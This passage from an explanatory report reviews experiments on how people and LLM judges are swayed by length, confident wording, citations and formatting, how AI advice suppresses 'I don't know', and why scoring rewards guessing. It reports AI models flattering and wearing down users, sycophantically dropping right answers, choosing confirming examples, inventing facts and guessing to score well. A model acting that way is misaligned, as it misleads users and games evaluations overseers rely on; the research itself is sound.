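| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |
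| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, as human readers do. The 2026 judges penalized padding despite instructions to ignore length, and this often kept the better answer from winning. They hardly ever chose the worse answer even without padding, so padding it could barely lower its share. The small figures for the worse answer therefore don't show that the judges ignored its padding.

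In the tests of padding and tone, both answers reach the correct result, and the worse one is only less clear and coherent. The figures therefore measure how judges' preferences shift, not whether they accept wrong answers. A careful person might also prefer a slightly muddled answer to a heavily padded one.

Model judges from 2024 and 2025 varied widely in their preference for longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length, and treated the two as equally good. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. When the shorter answer was instead a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges tested picked the complete answer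 at least 88% of the time, which suggests that a judge ignoring length altogether would lose some useful information.

Telling a judge not to be swayed by length has little effect. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, adding such an instruction left at least 97% of decisions unchanged. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a warning on mathematics questions designed to expose a preference for length. Gemma 4 26B chose the correct answer 76% of the time without the warning and 75% with it. Asking the model to check its verdict for signs of this bias and then decide again raised its accuracy to 92%.

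### Confident and hesitant wording

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, expressed confidence strongly affected readers' trust. Readers trusted an answer most when the explanation began with words such as "I am sure", less when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". The researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right, so it gave readers no information about accuracy.

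Readers may not have been reacting to tone alone. One question asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. A model told to sound doubtful may invent reasons for doubt, and readers then respond to those reasons as well as the tone.

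Model judges in 2024 also penalized hesitant wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER, which adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident" to answers without changing their content. The judges received a reference answer, so the phrases shouldn't have mattered, but GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers in neutral wording and only 73.7% in hesitant wording. For Llama 3 8B the figure fell from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts hardly changed.

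Hesitant wording made most judges stricter towards wrong answers too. Llama 3 8B caught 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers in neutral wording and 87% in hesitant wording. It treated hedging as evidence of error, whether or not the answer was wrong. Confident phrases didn't make the judges more lenient. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the right answers that contained them, slightly fewer than in neutral wording. Most of these judges were therefore most likely to accept an answer in neutral wording, while the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted an answer most when it was worded confidently.

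The EMBER experiments also tested nine human judges, who were right about 87% of the time whether the wording was neutral, confident or hesitant. These judges could compare each response with a reference answer, which probably explains why their results differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had no reference and often didn't know the subject. Confident wording seems to sway people mainly when they have nothing better to judge by, whereas hesitant wording influenced GPT-4o even when it had the right answer.

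Newer judges handle this cue better, at least when one answer is right and the other wrong. Yin and colleagues took 500 examples from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and had a model rewrite the wrong answers assertively and the correct ones hesitantly. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 93% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92%. The study had no neutral wording for comparison, but with scores this high, the tone can't have lowered any judge's overall accuracy by more than eight percentage points. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so the models may also have known the answers from training.

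Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the answers that a language model had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often, and GPT-4o's drop was similar. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to mark them down. Almost every judge rejected some of the rewritten answers and almost none rejected others, which fits that explanation. However, nobody asked people to judge the same pairs.

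### Citations and signs of authority

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some of them relevant and some random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking exposed the random ones or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

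The votes in *Search Arena* similarly favored answers with more citations, with a weight of 0.21. The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so both were associated with votes to nearly the same degree. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These are correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

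Researchers voting on answers in their own field are harder to impress. *SciArena* found that they preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim. Hou and colleagues found that they liked answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but that a one-standard-deviation increase in the total number of citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, evaluators who had or were studying for doctorates also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Both groups could open the sources. They differed from the public in expertise, motivation and the questions they asked, and the data can't show which of these made them more careful.

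Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and early model judges. In the table above, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 12 points more often when that answer included an invented citation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that a date label alone can also affect verdicts. GPT-4o favoured answers to everyday questions when they were labelled as from 2025 rather than 1950. Swapping the two labels shifted its verdicts by 30%, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16%.

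Two experiments on 2026 judges seem to give opposite results. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five judges chose answers with invented citations 14 to 39 points less often. But Yin and colleagues found that invented citations were the most misleading of the three cues they introduced. They added made-up studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers from TruthfulQA and left the correct answers plain.

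| Judge | Correct answer chosen when the wrong one cites fake studies | The same, after a warning about false authority | The same, after reviewing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

This test had no version without citations either, but the test of assertive wording offers a rough comparison because it drew on the same collection and used the same judges. In that test, the judges chose the correct answer 92 to 99% of the time, so most of the errors in the first column probably come from the citations and jargon rather than difficult questions.

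The two results may differ because the citations were attached to different kinds of answers. Many of the answers in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment needed no reference. One question asks an AI how far it is from Paris. An invented source looks odd there, and a judge can compare the answers without it. In Yin and colleagues' test, the citation supports a false factual claim, often one that many people believe, and a judge without access to sources has to weigh its own knowledge against what looks like published evidence. This explanation is untested, and the two experiments also used different models as judges, which could account for the difference.

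The warning worked much better for citations than it had for length. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors on the 500 examples. The warning corrected 62 of them, while having the model review its own verdict corrected only 28. During the review, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but concluded that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Like the proof-checking models that found more errors under different prompts, the judge had the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it to the verdict.

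The improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. In every example the answer with the citations was the wrong one, so a judge that learned to distrust citations would score well. That habit can lead to worse choices. In Lukassen and colleagues' results, when the better answer had an invented citation, the 2026 judges often abandoned it for a worse answer without one. All of those citations were invented too, so the results don't show whether the judges would treat genuine references the same way.

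### Formatting and orderly reasoning

Many model judges tend to choose answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one as plain prose and one formatted. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and two people chose it 57% on average. With only two people and 30 pairs, the human figure is imprecise, but the judges at the upper end clearly chose the formatted version more often than these two readers did.

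Formatting mattered much less when one answer was wrong. Yin and colleagues formatted wrong solutions to mathematics problems with typeset equations and labelled steps, and left correct solutions as plain text. The three judges chose the correct solution 91 to 98% of the time. Presentation seems to matter mainly when a judge considers the answers about equally good.

Lukassen and colleagues examined this directly using a cheaper type of judge that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. For most cues, adding the cue reversed 30% of the choices these judges had made with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those made with more than 90%. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation on the better answer overturned even confident choices. When a judge's decision between a right and a wrong answer is close, it usually can't answer the question itself, so surface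 cues are likely to do the most harm on the questions where the judge is already weakest.

Model judges have become better at noticing a bad argument hidden by an orderly explanation. In another CALM test, the researchers put a flaw in the reasoning of the better answer, which should make the judge switch to the other one. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in 62% of cases, GPT-4o in 97%, and the 2026 judges in 89 to 97%. This is easier than most checking because the judge can compare the flawed solution with a sound one. A verifier that sees only one long proof can't make that comparison, and even GPT-5 often failed to locate the first error in the competition proofs.

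Explanations mainly reassured the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, and even a short one made them more confident than the answer alone did. The researchers recorded the model's answer before asking for an explanation, so the model was justifying a choice it had already made. Readers who can't check the steps learn little from such an explanation, because the model writes one for its wrong answers too.

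People who know they are looking for errors can also be fooled. In *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators assess answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Le Chat over three rounds. The evaluators didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts then assessed the same answers before studying the evaluators' scores and comments.

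The evaluators tended to take long, dense answers and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant. They complained that some complete answers were too brief, and rarely objected to irrelevant additions. On a question about passengers' rights when a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the analysts found no matching gain in quality. The evaluators also mixed up separate criteria. In the first round, for example, they confused correctness with depth and seemed to score their overall impression.

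In the last round, some questions were about things that don't exist. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat said the charter was adopted in May 2025. Gemini recognised that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. Gemini also described the outcomes of an invented summit in Brussels, citing real sources on related subjects.

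The study illustrates how such errors get through better than it measures how often they do. The evaluators and analysts were all members of the research team, and nobody compared the same answer with and without its references or extra length. Still, the evaluators were academics who worked on communication technology and had been asked to look for problems, so they were better prepared than most people who consult a chatbot.

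### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers follow a model's expressed confidence, one remedy is to make its wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with data from their second experiment. They set two thresholds on the model's internal confidence and kept only the cases where the explanation said "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two, or "sure" above the upper one. In these cases readers' estimates were much closer to the models' real accuracy than with the default explanations. Readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with strong evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate evidence for PaLM 2.

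The researchers simulated this by selecting cases after the fact, so no participant read a series of answers with consistently matched wording. In real use, people might learn that the hedges are meaningful and rely on them more, or see so many that they stop noticing them. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same data, though the results didn't depend much on the exact values.

Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. At an AUROC of 0.75, given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model is more confident in the wrong one about a quarter of the time. The method will also fail on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time, if its internal confidence in them is high. The answer would then be worded "I am sure", and readers would trust it more than before.

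Model judges could also discourage models from expressing doubt. In another EMBER experiment, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither expressed doubt. When the researchers added hesitant phrases only to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%, although the content was the same. A developer who ranked or trained models with such a judge would penalise the wording that helps human readers. The 2026 judges in Yin and colleagues' test nearly always preferred a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one, but that test doesn't show how they would choose between two correct answers when only one is hesitant.

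Better-matched wording also didn't make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A well-placed "I am not sure" helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to correct it.

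## What an available AI answer does to a person's own judgement

People usually consult an AI to answer a question of their own rather than to grade its answer. They can then adopt the answer, reject it or admit that they don't know. Steyvers and colleagues' participants usually chose the same option as the model, but that doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway. To find out how an AI's answer affects people's judgement, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who work without AI.

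### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The three experiments and a small online repeat of the first had 1,372 participants in total.

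In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers was 73.2% across all the experiments, which included groups that had a time limit or received payment and feedback.

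Neither figure shows how many people the assistant misled, because many would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is more informative. If the assistant affected only the people who opened the chat, which they did on 52.8% of these puzzles, then wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. By the same reasoning, right advice led to about 46 more. The assumption looks reasonable, since participants in the second experiment who used the chat at most once did about as well as people without it.

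Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their accuracy over all puzzles was also higher, at about 51% compared with 46%, so some, but less than half, of the extra confidence was justified. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

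The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Time-limited participants who used the chat at least twice got 71.3% right when its answers were right, but 12.1% when its answers were wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to follow them.

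### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI's answer stops people from leaving a question unanswered when that would be the best response. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants typed their answers and could write "I don't know" or leave the space blank.

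In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the second experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. Consulting the AI was optional in both experiments.

The next three experiments also counted correct answers and offered half the participants money for accuracy. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

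| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 2: mean confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Study 4: correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

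Among unpaid participants in Study 2, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points came from fewer people declining to answer. The other 18 came from wrong answers replacing correct ones that people would have given without AI, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. People without AI had a realistic idea of how much they knew, with a mean confidence of 30 and 28% of answers correct. With AI, mean confidence was 76 and 10% of answers were correct.

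Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their threshold for answering when a fluent answer is available. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and people believe they now have the answer. Someone who feels 76% sure has no reason to write "I don't know". If this explanation is right, encouraging people to admit ignorance won't help much.

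### What payment and feedback repair

Paid participants in these studies earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. Payment made people consult the AI a little less (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in each study. Even so, paid participants with AI gave only a little over half as many correct answers as paid participants without it.

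Payment did even less to bring back "I don't know". In Study 2 it made no significant difference. In Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the rule accompanied every question, paid participants with AI declined to answer 7 or 8% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without it. Confidence among people with AI hardly changed, and the rule gave them no way to identify which of their answers were wrong. Based on Study 3's figures, participants with AI would have lost about 6 cents per question under the payment rule, and those without it about half a cent.

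In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Since payment and feedback came together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

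However, people in this group also did much better on their own.

| Correct answers in the third experiment | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered scores by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 in the motivated group, compared with working alone. Each person did only one puzzle without the assistant, so the difference between the groups could be chance. But there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. The motivated group's higher scores with a faulty assistant seem to come mostly from thinking harder about every puzzle.

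### Learning whether an advisor is reliable

A person who uses the same AI repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

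In the third experiment, the advisor argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The table shows how often people gave in.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants received no feedback |
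|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad advisor when they received feedback. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the participants abandoned a right answer to follow an advisor that had been wrong every time. The percentages are rough because each comes from about 50 people, but the first two experiments showed the same pattern.

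Feedback also increased over-reliance when the advisor's earlier answers had been good. All four figures in the table measure over-reliance, because the advisor was wrong in every final conversation. People who had seen four good answers confirmed gave up their own right answer 67% of the time when the advisor made its first error, far more often than people who had received the same good advice without confirmation.

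Even feedback didn't protect people well when they were unsure of their answer. In the first experiment, the final question was one that participants had answered with little confidence, and the advisor persuaded them 61% of the time even after four confirmed errors in a row. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same people gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, advisors with good and bad records both persuaded people about 90% of the time.

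People notice some errors without help. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they gave in 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet noticing errors didn't make them warier of the advisor in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

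The advisor's arguments mattered as well as its answer. Some participants saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct answer. This message changed 17% of final answers, while conversation with the advisor changed 42%. This is consistent with the finding that explanations raise readers' trust, though here the AI could also respond to each person's doubts.

### Human advisors, and arguing for the truth

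The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone received feedback. Over all the conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In the first conversation, before either advisor had a track record, people whose advisor disagreed with them switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%.

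A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, and one that had been right half the time succeeded 55% of the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to count as a difference. Jones and colleagues think the humans may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly.

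These advisors were not experts. They had taken the same quiz, and the researchers assigned them an answer to defend whether or not they believed it. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. The experiment therefore shows that a capable AI persuades people more easily than a stranger who knows little about the question. People might respond differently to an expert, such as a physicist.

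Jones and colleagues found that true answers were only slightly easier for an AI to defend than false ones. If the difference were much larger, people could usually get closer to the truth by discussing a question with an AI. The researchers pooled the first and final conversations from all four experiments, because the truth of the AI's answer didn't depend on its record in those conversations. When the AI disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong.

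Nearly all of the advantage of correct AI answers came from participants who were already confident. At 50% initial confidence, the AI was about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right. At 90%, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because participants who were confident and right were harder to persuade. But participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, where correct answers were barely more persuasive than wrong ones.

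Human advisors in the fourth experiment succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The gap was widest when they had to argue against their own original answer, perhaps because people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a smaller gap that fell just short of statistical significance. A lack of conviction may therefore be a less useful sign of a false answer when the advisor is an AI than when it is a person.

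Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability did better on the original questions, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Participants who enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### Challenging a wrong answer

A careful user who doubts an answer may ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and Hila Lifshitz, analysed 4,339 prompts.

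When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised more effort, but reached the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it used a wider range of appeals, citing its own credibility, logic and its partnership with the consultant. Randazzo worries that people will be persuaded or worn down.

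The conversations show how the model responded when consultants challenged it, but not how often a challenge made a wrong answer more convincing. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group of similar users who received a plain reply to the same challenge. Downes also points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the test had a correct answer. If a business case has several defensible solutions, a model that keeps defending one of them isn't necessarily making an error.

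Other models have the opposite fault and abandon right answers when a user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A user therefore can't be sure whether an answer was right from whether the model keeps it after an objection.

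Jones and colleagues' conversations suggest that a model's refusal to concede is only weak evidence that it is right. The AI advisors, which were instructed to persuade, conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. A concession was therefore strong evidence of an error. But a user who began by giving the advisor a 50% chance of being right should have raised that only to 52% when it didn't concede. GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. Without instructions to persuade, a model would probably concede more often, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

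### Examples that fit a person's own idea

An AI can also strengthen a mistaken belief without making a false statement. Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic psychology task in which people try to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers. All 557 participants started with 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another set that followed the real rule. They guessed again, saw one more set and made a third guess, rating their confidence each time.

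The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people start with a narrower guess, such as even numbers that go up by two. An example like 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't show that the guess is wrong. An example like 2, 8, 14 can, because it fits only the real rule.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last guess |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
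| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

When GPT-5.1 chose its own examples, the results were much like those of the version told to confirm people's guesses. Most participants in every group failed to find the rule, but those who saw random examples became less confident in their first idea. That drop in confidence is less certain than the other figures because 16% of the group didn't give a final rating. In a fifth group, where the AI was told to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The low success rate with the ordinary model therefore seems to come from examples that never conflicted with people's guesses, not from flattery.

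Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone considers the narrow rule and the real rule equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. If examples are random, a set like 8, 10, 12 is then ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the real one. After one such example, the person should be 91% sure of the narrow rule, and after two, 99%. (The one in ten is made up for illustration.)

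The calculation is correct for random examples, but the AI picked these because they fit the person's guess. It would have picked examples like them whichever rule was true, so they contain no information. A person who knew this would stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths generalise the point. Let d₀ be the first evidence, from which a person forms a guess, and d₁ an example that the AI generates from that guess. Then, averaged over all the guesses people might make and all the examples the AI might give,

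average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

for every possible rule h. As a group, people who trust the examples end up no closer to the truth than before they asked. Each of them, however, grows surer of whatever they happened to guess first, including those who guessed wrong.

A checker who tests each statement separately will miss this kind of error, because every example obeys the real rule. The choice of examples misleads people, and they can notice this only by asking what the AI might have left out. The task was abstract and had little at stake, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

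### When following the AI is reasonable

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong or unhelpful far more often than a good model is on ordinary questions. Someone whose AI is usually right does well to follow it most of the time, and might reasonably feel confident doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design answers this objection, because deferring to advice that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know beforehand. The participants couldn't tell that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone used to good answers from AI had reason to expect another good one.

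Shaw and Nave's results also partly support the objection. Although their assistant was wrong half the time, people who could use it did better overall than people who worked alone. Based on the first experiment's figures, access to the assistant would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, people would gain about 440 right answers and lose about 14 over 1,000 consultations. These estimates apply to puzzles that most people get wrong, and the benefit would be much smaller on tasks people already do well.

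The objection explains why people follow AI advice so readily, but people are still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the same experiment, users accepted 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 56%, barely better than the 50% they would get by accepting everything. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people accept its answers at those rates, 91.3% of the answers they adopt will be right, so a company that relies on its users to catch the AI's mistakes would gain about one percentage point in accuracy.

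Experiments that set the AI's error rate can therefore show what happens when an AI is wrong, but not how often people come to harm in ordinary use. Estimating that also requires the real error rate, and researchers can't simply multiply it by the share of errors people accepted in an experiment, because people's reactions depend on what they have seen before. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, confirmed good advice made people much more likely to accept a later error. As models improve, users will meet fewer errors but may accept a larger share of them. But five conversations in one sitting can't show what people learn over months about the subjects on which a particular model fails.

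The errors were also unusual. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the wrong answers that people are most tempted to give, and Jones and colleagues' advisors had instructions to be persuasive. The film questions produced natural errors, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of them correctly. Such models probably make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, where a user is even less likely to know the right answer.

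How much checking is reasonable also depends on the stakes. A participant who could gain or lose 10 cents had little reason to spend several minutes on a film question. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a check would catch every error, checking is worthwhile when an error would be more than 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. The lawyer in *Noland* could have checked each quotation quickly but didn't, which led to a $10,000 sanction.

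## How training produces confident wrong answers

People and model judges often accept a wrong answer because it reads well. The way developers train and test models helps produce such answers. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. Training on people's approval can also favour answers that look right, whether or not they are.

### Where false statements come from

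Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to give helpful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across many words, but no pattern predicts a birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

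Their proof connects writing statements with checking them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal share of false ones picked at random. A model can take this test by marking a statement true whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × its error rate on the test − V/E − δ

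Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining normally keeps small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so V/E is small too. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones gets about half of the test wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it writes must be false. The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

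A related result uses a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many facts this affects. The method estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because many texts mention it.

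These results apply only to calibrated models. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it predicts text very poorly. Later training could therefore remove many false statements by teaching models to decline to answer. GPT-4 became less calibrated on multiple-choice questions during reinforcement learning, but losing calibration doesn't by itself remove any errors. Kalai and colleagues think confident false answers persist largely because of how developers score models.

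### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 test questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table compares guessing on those other 40 questions with declining to answer them.

| | Always guesses | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 70 | 60 |
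| Score with one point off per error | 40 | 60 |
| Score with three points off per error | −20 | 60 |

On an ordinary test the guessing model wins by ten points, although 30 of its answers are wrong and the other model makes no errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

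This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, as in the payment rule for the film questions. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of two for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

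Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

Language models grade four of the ten tests, and their mistakes further increase the expected score from guessing. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a third of the wrong ones, about the same share as the verifier accepted on MATH-500. With a one-point penalty, a wrong guess loses only a third of a point on average. Guessing becomes worthwhile above 25% confidence instead of 50%, so a penalty that looks strict may be too weak if the grader misses errors.

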